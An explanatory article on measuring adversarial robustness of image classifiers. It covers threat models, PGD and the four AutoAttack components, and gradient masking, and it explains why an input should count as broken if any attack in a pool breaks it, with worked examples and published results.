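# Per-example worst-case robust accuracy: pooling the results of several adversarial attacks

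## Background: robust accuracy and the attacks used to estimate it

Adversarial robustness is a machine learning model's ability to keep giving correct outputs when someone deliberately alters its inputs to make it fail. Researchers measure it by running attacks on a trained model and counting the test inputs that the model still handles correctly. An attack is a program that searches for a change to each input that makes the model fail. No single attack works best on every model, so evaluators often run several and then have to combine the results into one figure. The per-example worst case counts an input as broken if any of the attacks breaks it. Most of the methods were developed for image classifiers, and the basic ideas are easiest to explain there.

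### Adversarial examples and threat models

An adversarial example is an input designed to make a model produce a wrong output. In *Explaining and Harnessing Adversarial Examples*, Goodfellow, Shlens and Szegedy (2014) took a photograph of a panda that the image classifier GoogLeNet labelled correctly and moved every pixel value up or down by 0.007, about the smallest step that an 8-bit image file can store. A person cannot tell the two pictures apart, but GoogLeNet labelled the altered one a gibbon.

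Such tiny changes can matter because they add up. Suppose that part of a network computes a weighted sum of $n$ pixel values, with weights of average absolute value $m$. If the attacker moves each value by $\varepsilon$ in the direction of its weight's sign, the sum shifts by $\varepsilon m n$. The shift grows with the number of pixels, even though each pixel changes by only $\varepsilon$. Goodfellow and colleagues argue that neural networks behave linearly enough for the same effect to occur in them.

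An evaluation needs a threat model that sets out what the attacker may do and know, because an attacker who could replace the panda with a photograph of a real gibbon would prove nothing about the classifier. *On Evaluating Adversarial Robustness* (Carlini, Athalye and colleagues, 2019) divides the threat model into the attacker's goals, capabilities and knowledge. The goal may be any wrong label (an untargeted attack) or one particular wrong label (a targeted attack). For images, the capability is usually a limit on the distance between the original and the altered picture. The most common distance is the $\ell_\infty$ norm, the largest change to any single pixel value. Image files store each colour value as a whole number from 0 to 255, so a limit of 8/255 lets the attacker change every value by at most 8. The $\ell_2$ norm is the square root of the sum of the squared changes, and a limit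 on it allows larger changes to a few pixels if the rest change very little.

Real attackers do not stay within such limits, and Carlini and colleagues call norm-bounded threat models "highly limited". They still defend using them, because the limits are exact, so a claim of robustness can be disproved, and because a model that fails under tiny changes will almost certainly fail under more realistic ones.

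### Robust accuracy

Clean accuracy is the share of unaltered test inputs that a model labels correctly. Robust accuracy is the share that it still labels correctly when the attacker may swap each input for the worst version that the threat model allows. For a model $f$, test inputs $x_1,\dots,x_n$ with correct labels $y_1,\dots,y_n$, and $S(x_i)$ for the set of allowed versions of $x_i$:

$$\text{robust accuracy}(f)=\frac{1}{n}\sum_{i=1}^{n}\;\min_{x'\in S(x_i)}\mathbf{1}\{f(x')=y_i\}$$

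The term $\mathbf{1}\{\cdot\}$ equals 1 when the predicted label is right and 0 when it is wrong, so the minimum is 0 if any allowed version of the input fools the model. Because the minimum is inside the sum, the attacker chooses an alteration separately for each input. The set $S(x_i)$ includes the unaltered input, so an input that the model already gets wrong counts as broken, and robust accuracy cannot exceed clean accuracy. In *Towards Deep Learning Models Resistant to Adversarial Attacks*, Mądry, Makelov and colleagues (2017) use the same structure with a loss in place of the indicator, averaging over the data the largest loss that the attacker can cause at each point. Their defense, adversarial training, fits the network to minimize that average.

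The gap between clean and robust accuracy is wide even for the best defenses. *VanillaBench* (Bunzel, 2026) collects the 98 defended models that the RobustBench leaderboard lists for CIFAR-10, a set of small photographs in ten classes, at the 8/255 limit. On average they reach 87.49% clean accuracy and 53.44% robust accuracy. The most robust model reaches 93.6% and 75.28%.

The robust figures in that comparison are estimates, because computing the minimum in the formula exactly is NP-hard for any interesting network. Croce and Hein (2019) point out in *Minimally distorted Adversarial Examples with a Fast Adaptive Boundary Attack* that exact methods exist for some types of network but do not scale to the sizes in common use. Random trials are no substitute for an attacker, who searches for failures deliberately. Carlini and colleagues calculate that if a system fails one time in a billion,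 a million random trials have just under a 0.1% chance of catching a single failure.

### Why attacks give only an upper bound

A successful attack yields an altered input, and anyone can run the model on it and read off the wrong label. That settles the question for this input. A failed attack settles nothing. Perhaps no adversarial example exists within the limit, or perhaps the search missed it, and the evaluator sees the same thing in both cases. The share of inputs that survive an attack therefore includes every input that is truly robust plus an unknown number on which the attack fell short:

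$$\text{true robust accuracy}\;\le\;\text{robust accuracy under any given attack}$$

An attack can miss adversarial examples that exist, so when two sound evaluations of one model on the same test inputs disagree, the lower figure is closer to the true robust accuracy. Athalye, Carlini and Wagner (2018) point out in *Obfuscated Gradients Give a False Sense of Security* that one working attack is enough to refute a defense, while its designer has to show that no attack can succeed.

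Occasionally a lower bound on robust accuracy is also available. In *Reliable Evaluation of Adversarial Robustness with an Ensemble of Diverse Parameter-free Attacks*, Croce and Hein (2020) attacked a handwritten-digit classifier that had been trained so that a computer could prove part of its robustness. The proofs guarantee a robust accuracy of at least 93.32%, and accuracy under the attacks is 93.96%, so the true value lies between the two. Most networks permit no such proof, because the proof techniques generally need a network built for them.

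A successful attack proves that a model is vulnerable on an example only if the altered input lies within the threat model. Zhang, Schlarmann and colleagues (2024), in *Evaluating the Robustness of the "Ensemble Everything Everywhere" Defense*, had to withdraw the results of an earlier version of their own attack because it broke this condition. The attack ran in several stages, and each stage measured the 8/255 limit from the previous stage's output instead of the original image, so the total change reached as much as ten times the limit. They now save the altered images to disk and check them with a separate script.

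### Projected gradient descent

The most popular attack is projected gradient descent, or PGD, which Mądry and colleagues established as the standard test. It starts at the original image or at a random point within the limit. It then computes the gradient of the model's loss with respect to the pixels, that is, the direction in which small pixel changes raise the loss fastest. It takes a step that way, moves the result back inside the limit if the step has left it, and repeats. For an $\ell_\infty$ limit, one step of size $\alpha$ is

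$$x^{t+1}=\Pi_{S(x)}\big(x^{t}+\alpha\,\mathrm{sign}(\nabla_x L(x^{t},y))\big)$$

where $L$ is the loss and $\Pi$ stands for the move back inside. The usual loss is cross-entropy, the negative logarithm of the probability that the model assigns to the correct class. The panda became a gibbon through a single large step of this kind. Evaluators often restart PGD from many random points, since each start may lead the search to a different place. Mądry and colleagues found that, on their networks, even 100,000 restarts per image ended at very similar loss values, and they conjectured that no other attack relying on gradients would do much better. They did not rule out isolated points with a far higher loss, and they concede that nobody can be certain that an attack has found the worst example.

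### The four parts of AutoAttack

Croce and Hein published AutoAttack, a fixed set of four attacks, in 2020. They chose attacks that work in different ways and kept all the settings constant so that evaluators don't need to tune anything for a new model. RobustBench still uses AutoAttack to score models.

**APGD with cross-entropy loss** is a version of PGD that adjusts its step size automatically. It searches within the perturbation limit for the image with the highest loss, without targeting a particular wrong label, and needs the gradient of the loss to do so. AutoAttack runs it once for 100 steps.

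**Targeted APGD with the DLR loss** runs the same kind of search towards one chosen wrong class at a time. The DLR (difference of logits ratio) loss is computed from the logits, the network's raw class scores before they are converted to probabilities. It divides the difference between the correct class's score and the target class's score by a spread among the top scores, so multiplying all the scores by a constant leaves the loss unchanged. The attack targets the nine wrong classes that the model scores highest, which is every wrong class on CIFAR-10 but only a small fraction of the 999 on ImageNet.

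**FAB**, the fast adaptive boundary attack, searches for the smallest change to an image that alters the model's predicted label. The decision boundary is the surface in the space of images where the prediction switches from one class to another. FAB uses the gradients of the logits to approximate this surface by a plane, then moves to the plane while staying close to the original image. Once it finds an image that the model misclassifies, it steps back towards the original and tries to cross the boundary closer to it. In AutoAttack, FAB also works through nine target classes.

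**Square Attack** (Andriushchenko, Croce and colleagues, 2019) uses no gradients. For the $\ell_\infty$ limit, the search begins by adding thin vertical stripes to the image. It then repeatedly picks a square patch at a random position, changes the colours in it as far as the limit allows, and keeps the change only if it moves the model's scores closer to a mistake. The patches shrink as the search goes on. AutoAttack allows 5,000 queries, each of which runs the model on one candidate image.

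Unlike the other three attacks, FAB minimizes the size of the perturbation. APGD and Square Attack search for any misclassified image within a limit the evaluator sets beforehand, so a different limit requires a new run. For each image, FAB returns the distance to the closest misclassified image it finds. The evaluator can compare these distances with any limit afterwards and so obtain robust accuracy at every threshold from one run. FAB's strength relative to PGD varied by dataset in the comparisons that Croce and Hein ran under $\ell_\infty$ limits. On CIFAR-10 and the digit set MNIST, FAB was the best attack in 17 of 30 cases, against 12 for PGD with the same number of restarts. On a reduced version of ImageNet, PGD was best in 13 of 15 cases and FAB in 3, ties included.

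APGD and FAB are white-box attacks, which need the network's weights to compute gradients. Square Attack is a black-box attack, which only submits inputs and reads outputs. It is score-based, meaning that it uses the score of every class, while decision-based attacks use only the final label and usually need many more queries. A black-box attack is still a fair test under a white-box threat model, because an attacker with full access doesn't have to use all of it. Evaluators normally assume full access, following the principle from cryptography that a defense should not depend on keeping its workings secret.

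### Gradient masking

White-box attacks have more information than black-box attacks, so they should succeed more often. When they don't, the usual reason is gradient masking, which means that the model's gradients are missing, vanishingly small, or don't point towards nearby adversarial examples. An attack that follows gradients then stalls, but an attack that works differently may succeed on the same image, because masking makes adversarial examples harder to find by following gradients but doesn't remove them.

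The scale of a network's scores alone can make PGD overestimate robust accuracy. When a model assigns the correct class a probability extremely close to 1, the gradient of the cross-entropy loss becomes so small that the computer rounds it to zero, and PGD has no direction to follow. Croce and Hein found this problem in a CIFAR-10 network that had 90.2% robust accuracy under PGD. They divided all the network's scores by a million, which restored the gradients without changing any decisions, since the highest score stays the highest. PGD then reduced robust accuracy to 12.9%, and to 2.5% with a larger step size. FAB, which depends only on the direction of the gradients of score differences, reduced it to 0.3% without this rescaling.

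Masking can also depend on the threat model. Andriushchenko and colleagues took a digit classifier adversarially trained against $\ell_\infty$ changes and attacked it under an $\ell_2$ limit of 2.5. One run of PGD left 69.2% robust accuracy, and a hundred restarts left 36.0%. A single run of Square Attack left 2.4%, so an evaluator using only PGD would have reported a figure fifteen times too high even with a hundred restarts.

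Many published defenses seemed strong because of this effect. Athalye and colleagues examined nine defenses from the ICLR 2018 conference and found that seven relied on designs that made gradients useless. Some contained operations without a proper derivative, some drew random numbers at run time, and some chained so many computations that the gradient exploded or vanished. New attacks broke six of the seven completely and the other partially.

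The same paper lists warning signs. Suspicion is in order if

- one-step attacks beat attacks with many steps;
- black-box attacks beat white-box attacks;
- random sampling finds adversarial examples that gradient attacks miss;
- a larger limit does not raise the success rate;
- an attack with no effective limit still fails on some inputs.

The last sign is easy to check, because an attacker who can change every pixel at will should always succeed. For example, *Busting the Paper Ballot* (2025), a study of machine learning in voting, reports that a gradient attack on one small network still left 16% robust accuracy with the limit at 255/255. A model that shows none of the five signs may still mask its gradients, as Popovic, Paudel and colleagues (2022) show in *Gradient Obfuscation Checklist Test Gives a False Sense of Security*. Looking for suspicious components does not help much either,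 since *A Curious Case of Remarkable Resilience to Gradient Attacks* (2024) documents strong masking in models that are differentiable from end to end.

Gradient-free attacks can fail too. Score-based ones need informative scores, and Carlini and colleagues warn that a model that thresholds its outputs can defeat them. All four attacks in AutoAttack may also miss adversarial images that a different attack would find. Zhang and colleagues tested the "ensemble everything everywhere" defense, which combines the predictions of several network layers on randomly distorted copies of the image. On 100 CIFAR-10 images, they measured 61.8% robust accuracy under AutoAttack. They suspected that the rule for combining predictions was hindering the attacks, so they wrote adaptive attacks, meaning attacks designed for this one defense. These attacks searched for adversarial images on a copy of the model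 that used a plain average instead of that rule, then tested those images on the original. Robust accuracy fell to about 11%.

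## Counting an input as broken if any attack breaks it

An evaluator who has run several attacks on the same model and test inputs can summarize the results as one number in two ways. The worst-attack figure is the robust accuracy under the single attack that does best on the whole test set. Pooled robust accuracy, or the per-example worst case, is the share of inputs on which every attack fails. The pool is the set of attacks, restarts and settings whose results the evaluator combines. Restarting PGD from many random points and counting an input as broken if any restart succeeds is already pooling, since each restart acts as a separate attack.

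### The two formulas

Suppose an evaluator runs $k$ attacks on $n$ test inputs. Let $e_{ij}$ equal 1 if attack $j$ breaks input $i$ and 0 if it fails. For inputs that the model already gets wrong, $e_{ij}=1$ for every attack. The error rate under attack $j$ is then $E_j=\frac{1}{n}\sum_i e_{ij}$, and the two ways of combining the attacks are

$$\text{worst-attack error}=\max_{j}\;\frac{1}{n}\sum_{i=1}^{n}e_{ij}
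\qquad\qquad
\text{pooled error}=\frac{1}{n}\sum_{i=1}^{n}\;\max_{j}\,e_{ij}$$

Subtracting either error from 1 gives the corresponding robust accuracy. The two formulas differ only in the order of averaging over inputs and taking the maximum over attacks. The worst-attack error averages first, so it uses a single attack for the whole test set, while the pooled error takes the maximum first, so it counts an input as broken if any of the attacks breaks it.

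True robust accuracy depends on the worst version of each input in the whole allowed set $S(x_i)$. A pool checks only a few candidates from that set, one from each attack, and may miss the worst one. Pooled robust accuracy is therefore an upper bound on the true value, at least as tight as the bound from any single attack in the pool. *Solving adversarial examples requires solving exponential misalignment* (2026) applies this rule with AutoAttack, counting an image as robustly classified if none of the attacks finds an adversarial version.

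### How far apart the two figures can be

The pooled error always lies between the largest single error rate and the sum of the error rates:

$$\max_j E_j\;\le\;\text{pooled error}\;\le\;\min\Big(1,\;\sum_{j=1}^{k}E_j\Big)$$

The lower bound holds because, on every input $i$, the maximum over all attacks is at least $e_{ij}$ for any attack $j$. Averaging over the inputs shows that the pooled error is at least $E_j$ for every attack $j$, including the one with the highest error rate.

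For the upper bound, note that the largest of several numbers that are all 0 or 1 can't exceed their sum. So $\max_j e_{ij}\le\sum_j e_{ij}$ on every input, and averaging both sides gives

$$\frac{1}{n}\sum_i\max_j e_{ij}\;\le\;\frac{1}{n}\sum_i\sum_j e_{ij}\;=\;\sum_j E_j$$

The cap at 1 is there because no more than all of the inputs can break.

The pooled error equals the lower bound when one attack breaks every input that any other attack breaks, and it equals the sum when no two attacks break the same input. Since no $E_j$ is larger than the worst-attack error, pooling $k$ attacks can multiply that error by at most $k$.

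The upper bound is looser than necessary for a model that makes mistakes on unaltered inputs, because the sum counts those mistakes once per attack. If $c$ is the error rate on unaltered inputs, counting them once gives a bound of $c+\sum_j(E_j-c)$. With error rates of 40%, 40% and 30%, the plain sum is 110%, which is uninformative because an error rate can't exceed 100%. If $c$ is 10%, the corrected bound is 90%.

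The pooled error depends on which inputs each attack breaks, so a reader can't narrow the range any further from the error rates alone.

### An example with ten inputs

Suppose a model labels ten unaltered inputs correctly and an evaluator runs three attacks on each. Attack A breaks inputs 1 to 4, attack B breaks inputs 3 to 6, and attack C breaks inputs 1, 2 and 7.

| | 1 | 2 | 3 | 4 | 5 | 6 | 7 | 8 | 9 | 10 | Error rate |
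|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Attack A | × | × | × | × | | | | | | | 40% |
| Attack B | | | × | × | × | × | | | | | 40% |
| Attack C | × | × | | | | | × | | | | 30% |
| Pool | × | × | × | × | × | × | × | | | | 70% |

The worst-attack error is 40% and the pooled error is 70%, so the evaluator could report a robust accuracy of either 60% or 30% for the same model and attacks. The model can't have 60% robust accuracy, because the evaluator already has adversarial versions of seven of the ten inputs.

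An attack's own error rate is also a poor guide to how much it adds to the pooled error. Removing C, the weakest of the three attacks, would lower the pooled error from 70% to 60%. Removing A would leave it at 70%, because B and C between them break every input that A breaks.

The worst-attack figure can even rank two models in the wrong order. Suppose that attack A breaks inputs 1 to 5 on a second model, B breaks 1 to 4 and C breaks 1 to 3. The worst-attack error and the per-example worst-case error are then both 50%, because A's successes include all the others. The first model has the lower worst-attack error, 40% against 50%, but an attacker who can pick the attack for each input breaks seven inputs on the first model and only five on the second.

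Goodfellow (2018), in *New CleverHans Feature*, gives an extreme example of the gap between worst-attack error and pooled error. Suppose there are $n$ inputs and $n$ attacks, and attack $i$ breaks only input $i$. Every attack has an error rate of $1/n$, so the worst-attack error is also $1/n$, while the pooled error is 100%. With a hundred inputs, the worst-attack error is 1%, and it approaches zero as $n$ grows, even though the model fails on every input. Real attacks overlap far more than this, but the example shows that no general correction factor can convert a worst-attack figure into a pooled one.

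### Where the recommendation came from

Goodfellow noted that choosing the strongest attack for each situation is a common principle in computer security, but did not know where it began. For adversarial examples, Athalye and colleagues advised in 2018 running many attacks and reporting the mean over the best attack for each image. This was not yet standard advice. In May 2018, Carlini, one of the same researchers, asked evaluators in *Recommendations for Evaluating Adversarial Example Defenses* only to compare defenses under the worst attack. If one defense does better against a weak attack and another does better against a strong one, the second defense is better.

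Goodfellow named the method attack bundling and added it to CleverHans, a software library of attacks. The report criticizes two kinds of table that were common in papers on defenses. One of them, the "many attack table", lists only the error rate under each attack. In Goodfellow's invented example, a model has 1% error with no attack and 3%, 11% and 99% under three attacks. An attacker will use the third, so the lower error rates under the other two can mislead a reader about how well the defense works. Such tables can still help diagnose problems. For example, a model that resists gradient attacks but fails against adversarial examples made on a different model is probably masking its gradients.

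A "worst attack table" adds a column with the maximum error rate, 99% in this case. The maximum describes an attacker who tries several algorithms, then uses the one with the highest error rate on every input. Goodfellow accepts such a table as evidence that a defense is broken. It is weak evidence that a defense works, because different attacks may succeed on different inputs, which a low maximum doesn't show.

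In February 2019 Carlini and colleagues, with Goodfellow among them, made per-example reporting part of their evaluation checklist. They write $f(a(x))$ for the model's result on the version of input $x$ that attack $a$ produces. If $f$ is 1 for a correct label and 0 for a wrong one, their recommendation is to report

$$\operatorname*{mean}_{x\in\mathcal{X}}\;\min_{a\in\mathcal{A}}f(a(x))
\qquad\text{instead of}\qquad
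\min_{a\in\mathcal{A}}\;\operatorname*{mean}_{x\in\mathcal{X}}f(a(x))$$

This compares pooled robust accuracy with the worst-attack figure. The minimum replaces the maximum because $f$ counts correct answers instead of errors. Carlini has since marked the 2018 advice as out of date and refers readers to the joint paper.

Carlini and colleagues call per-example reporting "strictly more useful", but they put it in the part of the checklist that applies to fewer evaluations, and they concede that the worst single attack often comes very close to the per-example result. In Goodfellow's own trial on a digit classifier, pooling two versions of PGD with random noise was likewise only slightly stronger than the better PGD alone. The gap depends on the model and the attacks, and the evaluator can't know its size without looking at individual inputs.

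Carlini and colleagues also favor pooling because it helps compare defenses. Papers sometimes report that defense A is more robust than B against one attack and less robust against another. Those results don't establish which defense is better, especially if one of the attacks is weak. Pooling gives each defense a single figure. The comparison still requires the same threat model for both defenses and, to be fair, equal effort in attacking them.

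### Running the attacks in sequence

Pooling can also take less computation than finding the worst attack. The worst-attack figure needs each attack's error rate on the whole test set, so every attack has to run on every input. For the pooled figure, one success is enough to count an input as broken, so Goodfellow advises an attacker who wants the highest error rate to stop attacking an input once it is broken.

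1. Run the model on the unaltered inputs and mark those it gets wrong as broken.
2. Run an attack on the inputs that are still unbroken, and save the altered version that it returns for each.
3. Check that each altered version is within the threat model and that the model mislabels it. If it passes, mark the input as broken. If it doesn't, the input stays among the survivors.
4. Enter the results in a table with a row for each input and a column for each attack.
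5. Pass the survivors to the next attack, and repeat until there are no attacks or no survivors left.
6. Divide the number of survivors by the number of test inputs, including those that the model got wrong in step 1.

In the ten-input example, A runs on all ten inputs and breaks four. B runs on the remaining six and breaks inputs 5 and 6. C runs on the remaining four and breaks input 7. This takes 20 runs, compared with 30 for running every attack on every input.

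The savings on real models can be larger, because the first attack often breaks a large share of the test set. On the CIFAR-10 classifier of Mądry and colleagues, Croce and Hein measured 87.14% clean accuracy and 44.75% robust accuracy under APGD with the cross-entropy loss. CIFAR-10 has 10,000 test images, so the first attack runs on 8,714 of them and the next on only 4,475.

#### Why the order affects only the cost

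The order of the three attacks changes the number of runs. Running B, then C, then A takes 19 runs, because B and C break all seven vulnerable inputs and leave only three for A. Running C, then A, then B takes 22. The pooled error is 70% each time, because an input counts as broken if at least one attack succeeds on it, and the order doesn't affect whether one does. Skipping an input that is already broken can only miss another success on that input, which wouldn't change the pooled error.

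This reasoning requires a deterministic model, which always gives the same output for the same input. If the model uses random numbers when it runs, a recorded success may be luck. The attacks must also be independent of each other. If one attack starts from an image that another attack altered, its result can depend on the earlier attack, and the evaluator should treat the two as a single attack.

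The order of the attacks doesn't change the robust accuracy, so evaluators can choose it to save computation. Fast attacks that break many inputs should run first, so that fewer inputs are left for the slow ones. In AutoAttack, for example, it makes sense to run APGD with the cross-entropy loss before targeted APGD, which takes nine times as many steps.

#### What to keep in the table

The order does affect how many successes each attack records. If the evaluator runs A, B and C in that order, C's column shows one success, although C can break three inputs. If A runs last, its column shows none. The table should therefore distinguish inputs that survived an attack from inputs on which the attack never ran. Measuring each attack's own error rate, or the overlap between attacks, requires all 30 runs.

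A full table also helps to detect gradient masking. Carlini and colleagues expect very few inputs on which a gradient-free attack succeeds and gradient-based attacks fail. If there are many, they advise checking whether those inputs have anything in common and why the gradient-based attacks failed on them. Comparing only the overall error rates could miss the problem, because a gradient-free attack can break fewer inputs overall and still break many that the gradient-based attack can't.

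Some software does the pooling automatically. SecML-Torch's *Restarts and Ensembles*, a tutorial for a Python library, runs PGD several times and computes robust accuracy across the runs. It also shows a function that picks, for each image, the altered version with the highest loss. Selecting by loss can discard a successful attack when there are more than two classes. Suppose the model gives one altered version a probability of 0.30 for the correct class and 0.10 for each of seven others. It still labels that version correctly, with a cross-entropy loss of $-\ln 0.30\approx1.20$. Suppose it gives another version 0.45 for the correct class and 0.55 for a single wrong one. It mislabels that version, but the loss is only about 0.80. Selecting the highest loss therefore keeps the version that the model labels correctly. This problem doesn't appear in the tutorial's results because PGD breaks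 all 20 test images in every run. Goodfellow's rule avoids it by preferring a misclassified version to a correctly classified one, whatever the loss.

### Checking that each success is valid

Croce and Hein define an adversarial example as an altered input that the model mislabels, that is within the allowed distance of the original, and that lies in the model's input domain. For images, the last condition usually means that every pixel value is between 0 and 1. The evaluator should check all three conditions on the saved input, without relying on the attack's own code.

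The check for a wrong label has to use the complete defended model, because some attacks search on a simplified copy, and an image that fools the copy may not fool the original. If the threat model accepts any wrong label, a targeted attack also succeeds when the model chooses a wrong class other than the target. Scionis, Melis and colleagues (2026) count such cases in *Adversarial Frontiers*, since the target only helps steer the search.

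The distance check has to use the threat model's norm and measure from the original input. This is easy to get wrong when pooling attacks written for different norms. A CIFAR-10 image has $32\times32\times3=3{,}072$ colour values. An attack that changes each of them by 8/255 stays within the usual $\ell_\infty$ limit, but the $\ell_2$ size of the change is $\sqrt{3072}\times 8/255\approx1.74$, more than three times the usual $\ell_2$ limit of 0.5. The output of an $\ell_\infty$ attack can still count under an $\ell_2$ threat model if it falls within the $\ell_2$ limit, because the method used to find it doesn't matter. Carlini and colleagues regard successes outside the stated threat model as useful research, but they don't count them as breaking the defense.

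These checks matter more for a pooled figure than for a worst-attack figure. Suppose a fourth attack, D, measures distances wrongly and falsely reports that it has broken inputs 8 and 9 in the ten-input example. D's error rate is only 20%, so the worst-attack error stays at 40%. The pooled error, however, rises from 70% to 90%, and the other attacks' results can't correct this because one reported success is enough to mark an input as broken. False successes also accumulate as the pool grows, as real ones do.

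Running the attacks in sequence makes false successes harder to correct. If D runs first, A, B and C never run on inputs 8 and 9, so deleting D's column leaves two inputs that no valid attack has tested. The evaluator then has to run the other attacks on them. Saving the altered inputs lets the evaluator find the false successes later without repeating every attack. An attack with the opposite fault, missing adversarial examples it should have found, only wastes computation, because the other attacks still run on those inputs.

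### Pooling by the smallest successful change

A pooled figure at one limit, such as 8/255, leaves open what happens at 4/255 or 12/255. Attacks that minimize the size of the change, as FAB does, make it possible to cover all limits at once. For each input $x$, let $d_a(x)$ be the size of the smallest change with which attack $a$ fools the model. Scionis and colleagues pool the attacks by taking the smallest of these distances,

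$$d(x)=\min_{a\in\mathcal{A}}d_a(x)$$

and then compute the share of inputs that survive at each limit $\varepsilon$:

$$\rho(\varepsilon)=\frac{1}{n}\sum_{x}\mathbf{1}\{d(x)>\varepsilon\}$$

An input the model gets wrong without any change has distance zero, so the curve starts at clean accuracy and falls as the limit grows. Because each $d_a(x)$ comes from a successful attack, it can't be smaller than the true minimum distance, so the curve is an upper bound on robust accuracy at every limit. Scionis and colleagues call this best result from a given pool the attack frontier.

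The following invented example has four inputs and two attacks, with all distances in units of 1/255.

| Input | Attack A | Attack B | Pool |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 2 | 6 | 2 |
| 2 | 5 | 3 | 3 |
| 3 | 9 | 10 | 9 |
| 4 | 12 | 7 | 7 |

At a limit of 4/255, each attack breaks one input and leaves 75% robust accuracy. They break different inputs, so the pooled figure is 50%. At 8/255, A leaves 50% and B leaves 25%. The pooled figure is also 25%, because B now breaks every input that A breaks. The gap between the pooled figure and the figure for the strongest single attack therefore depends on the limit, and a comparison at only one limit can miss it.

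The ranking of defenses also depends on the limit. Scionis and colleagues tested 20 CIFAR-10 models and 10 ImageNet models. When they changed the limit from the one RobustBench uses, 17 of the CIFAR-10 models moved at least five places under the $\ell_2$ norm, and all ten ImageNet models moved at least two places under the $\ell_\infty$ norm.

To produce a full curve, the evaluator can't stop at the first success, because another attack may break the same input with a smaller change. Every attack therefore has to run on every input, which would bring the ten-input example back up to 30 runs. Attacks that search within a fixed limit, such as PGD, are also awkward to include because they tend to use the whole limit, so the change they find is often much larger than necessary. Carlini and colleagues suggest a binary search for each input, which tries the attack at a middle limit, then moves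 to a smaller limit if it succeeds or a larger one if it fails. Scionis and colleagues instead approximated AutoAttack's curve by running it at ten limits for each model and drawing straight lines between the results.

Pooling also works with other measures of success. Some defenses refuse to answer when the model's confidence is below a threshold, so an attacker needs a wrong answer with confidence above it. In Goodfellow's method, the attacker keeps the most confident wrong answer from any attack on each input. An attacker who knows the threshold can focus computation on the inputs that don't yet have a wrong answer above it.

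### What the rule assumes about the attacker

The pooled figure estimates robust accuracy without assuming anything about how attackers behave. Each valid success is an input within the threat model that the model gets wrong, whether or not a real attacker would find it. Using the figure to forecast how often real attacks will succeed does require assumptions. The forecast is right only for an attacker who can try many attacks on one input and check which worked before having to act. Goodfellow discusses several attackers who can't do this.

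An attacker who has no copy of the model but can send it inputs and see the outputs can still try every altered version and use the best one. An attacker who sees no outputs has to guess which version will work. In the ten-input example, always using A would break 40% of the inputs, and picking one of the three attacks at random would break 37% on average. Reaching the pooled figure of 70% would take a correct guess on every vulnerable input. Goodfellow replies that the attacker can train or obtain other models and send whichever version fools the most of them. Adversarial examples often carry over from one model to another, so this should improve the guesses, but it can't guarantee the right choice. For an attacker who sees no outputs, the pooled figure is the most that the attacks in the pool could achieve, and the real success rate will probably be lower.

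A service might also ban users who seem to be testing attacks. Goodfellow answers that attackers with their own copy of the model can run all the attacks there and submit only the version that works, so no failed attempts reach the service. This answers the objection under the usual white-box threat model, but it doesn't help an attacker who can reach the model only through the service. If the service allowed two attempts per input in the ten-input example, submitting the results of A and B would break 60% of the inputs, and submitting those of B and C would break 70%, but the attacker would need to know in advance which pair to use. A strict ban can also stop an attack before it has produced anything to submit, since Square Attack alone may need thousands of queries for one image. A pooled figure that includes such attacks is therefore too pessimistic for a service that enforces a low query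 limit, provided that attackers can't get around the limit by opening new accounts.

Time is the hardest of the three constraints to dismiss. Goodfellow concedes that even an attacker with a perfect copy may be unable to pool many attacks if the input isn't known in advance and the attacker has to respond quickly, for example to alter a live camera image. Running the attacks in parallel would help, because the total time would be that of the slowest attack, but even one attack may take too long.

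Athalye and colleagues object to artificially limiting an attacker's computation. They don't regard a defense that takes ten seconds to break as more robust than one that takes one second. Carlini and colleagues want evaluators to assume an "infinitely thorough" attacker who spends as long as it takes to develop the best attack. Their position makes sense for research on models, because computers get faster and attacks get more efficient, while the adversarial examples remain. For a particular system with a real deadline, the evaluator can write the deadline into the threat model and pool only the attacks that finish in time. The result describes that system under that deadline, and a faster attack could make it obsolete even if the model doesn't change.

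## How much complementary attacks add

Running several attacks helps an evaluator in two ways. An attack that works well on most models can fail badly on a particular one, where another attack may still succeed. Attacks that do about equally well overall may also be complementary, meaning that they succeed on different inputs and so break more inputs together than any of them does alone. Croce and Hein give both reasons for the variety of attacks in AutoAttack. Liu, Peng and Tang (2022), in *Reliable Robustness Evaluation via Automatically Constructed Attack Ensembles*, likewise expect a pool's strength to depend heavily on how complementary its attacks are.

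The insurance doesn't require pooling. An evaluator who runs every attack and reports the worst-attack figure has already avoided relying on an attack that failed. Pooling adds only the inputs that the best single attack misses. To separate the two benefits, let $R_j$ be a model's robust accuracy under attack $j$, $R_{\text{best}}$ the lowest of these figures, and $R_{\text{pool}}$ the pooled robust accuracy. Then

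$$R_j-R_{\text{pool}}=\underbrace{(R_j-R_{\text{best}})}_{\text{shortfall}}+\underbrace{(R_{\text{best}}-R_{\text{pool}})}_{\text{gap}}$$

The shortfall is the error from running only attack $j$ when another attack does better on that model. Running the whole pool removes this error. The gap is the share of inputs that the best single attack misses but another attack in the pool breaks, and it comes from complementary attacks.

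### Insurance: AutoAttack on 49 models

Croce and Hein ran each of AutoAttack's four attacks separately on 49 deterministic models and also pooled the results, so both quantities can be calculated from their tables. The models cover CIFAR-10, CIFAR-100, MNIST and ImageNet and came from papers published from 2018 to 2020, so the figures show how the attacks compared on the defenses of that time.

AutoAttack gave a lower robust accuracy than the original papers had reported for 48 of the 49 models. The difference was more than 10 percentage points for 13 models and more than 30 points for 8. For the one exception, AutoAttack's figure was 0.03 points higher, and the original evaluation had used PGD with 180 restarts. Targeted APGD alone gave a lower figure than the original paper for 45 of the models, so most of these corrections didn't depend on pooling.

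The next table compares each attack with the best of the four on the same model. Shortfalls are in percentage points, and a tie counts for both attacks.

| Attack | Models on which it was best | Average shortfall | Largest shortfall |
|---|---|---|---|
| APGD with cross-entropy | 0 | 9.1 | 89.5 |
| Targeted APGD | 35 | 0.7 | 11.9 |
| FAB | 6 | 3.4 | 58.8 |
| Square Attack | 10 | 14.0 | 88.5 |

In their text, Croce and Hein give 70 points as the largest shortfall for Square Attack. That matches their main table, but one model in their appendix kept 88.55% robust accuracy under Square Attack and 0.01% under targeted APGD.

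A single attack fell furthest short of the pooled result on a CIFAR-10 model by Pang and colleagues with 93.52% clean accuracy. APGD with the cross-entropy loss left 89.48% robust accuracy, so an evaluator using only that attack would have concluded that the model was almost unaffected. Targeted APGD and FAB each left 0.00%. The gap between the best single attack and the pooled result is therefore zero, and running several attacks helped only by protecting the evaluator from relying on a weak one.

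FAB failed completely on a model by Xiao and colleagues. It left robust accuracy at 79.28%, the same as clean accuracy, so it broke none of the images that the model had labelled correctly. Square Attack reduced robust accuracy on the same model to 20.44%.

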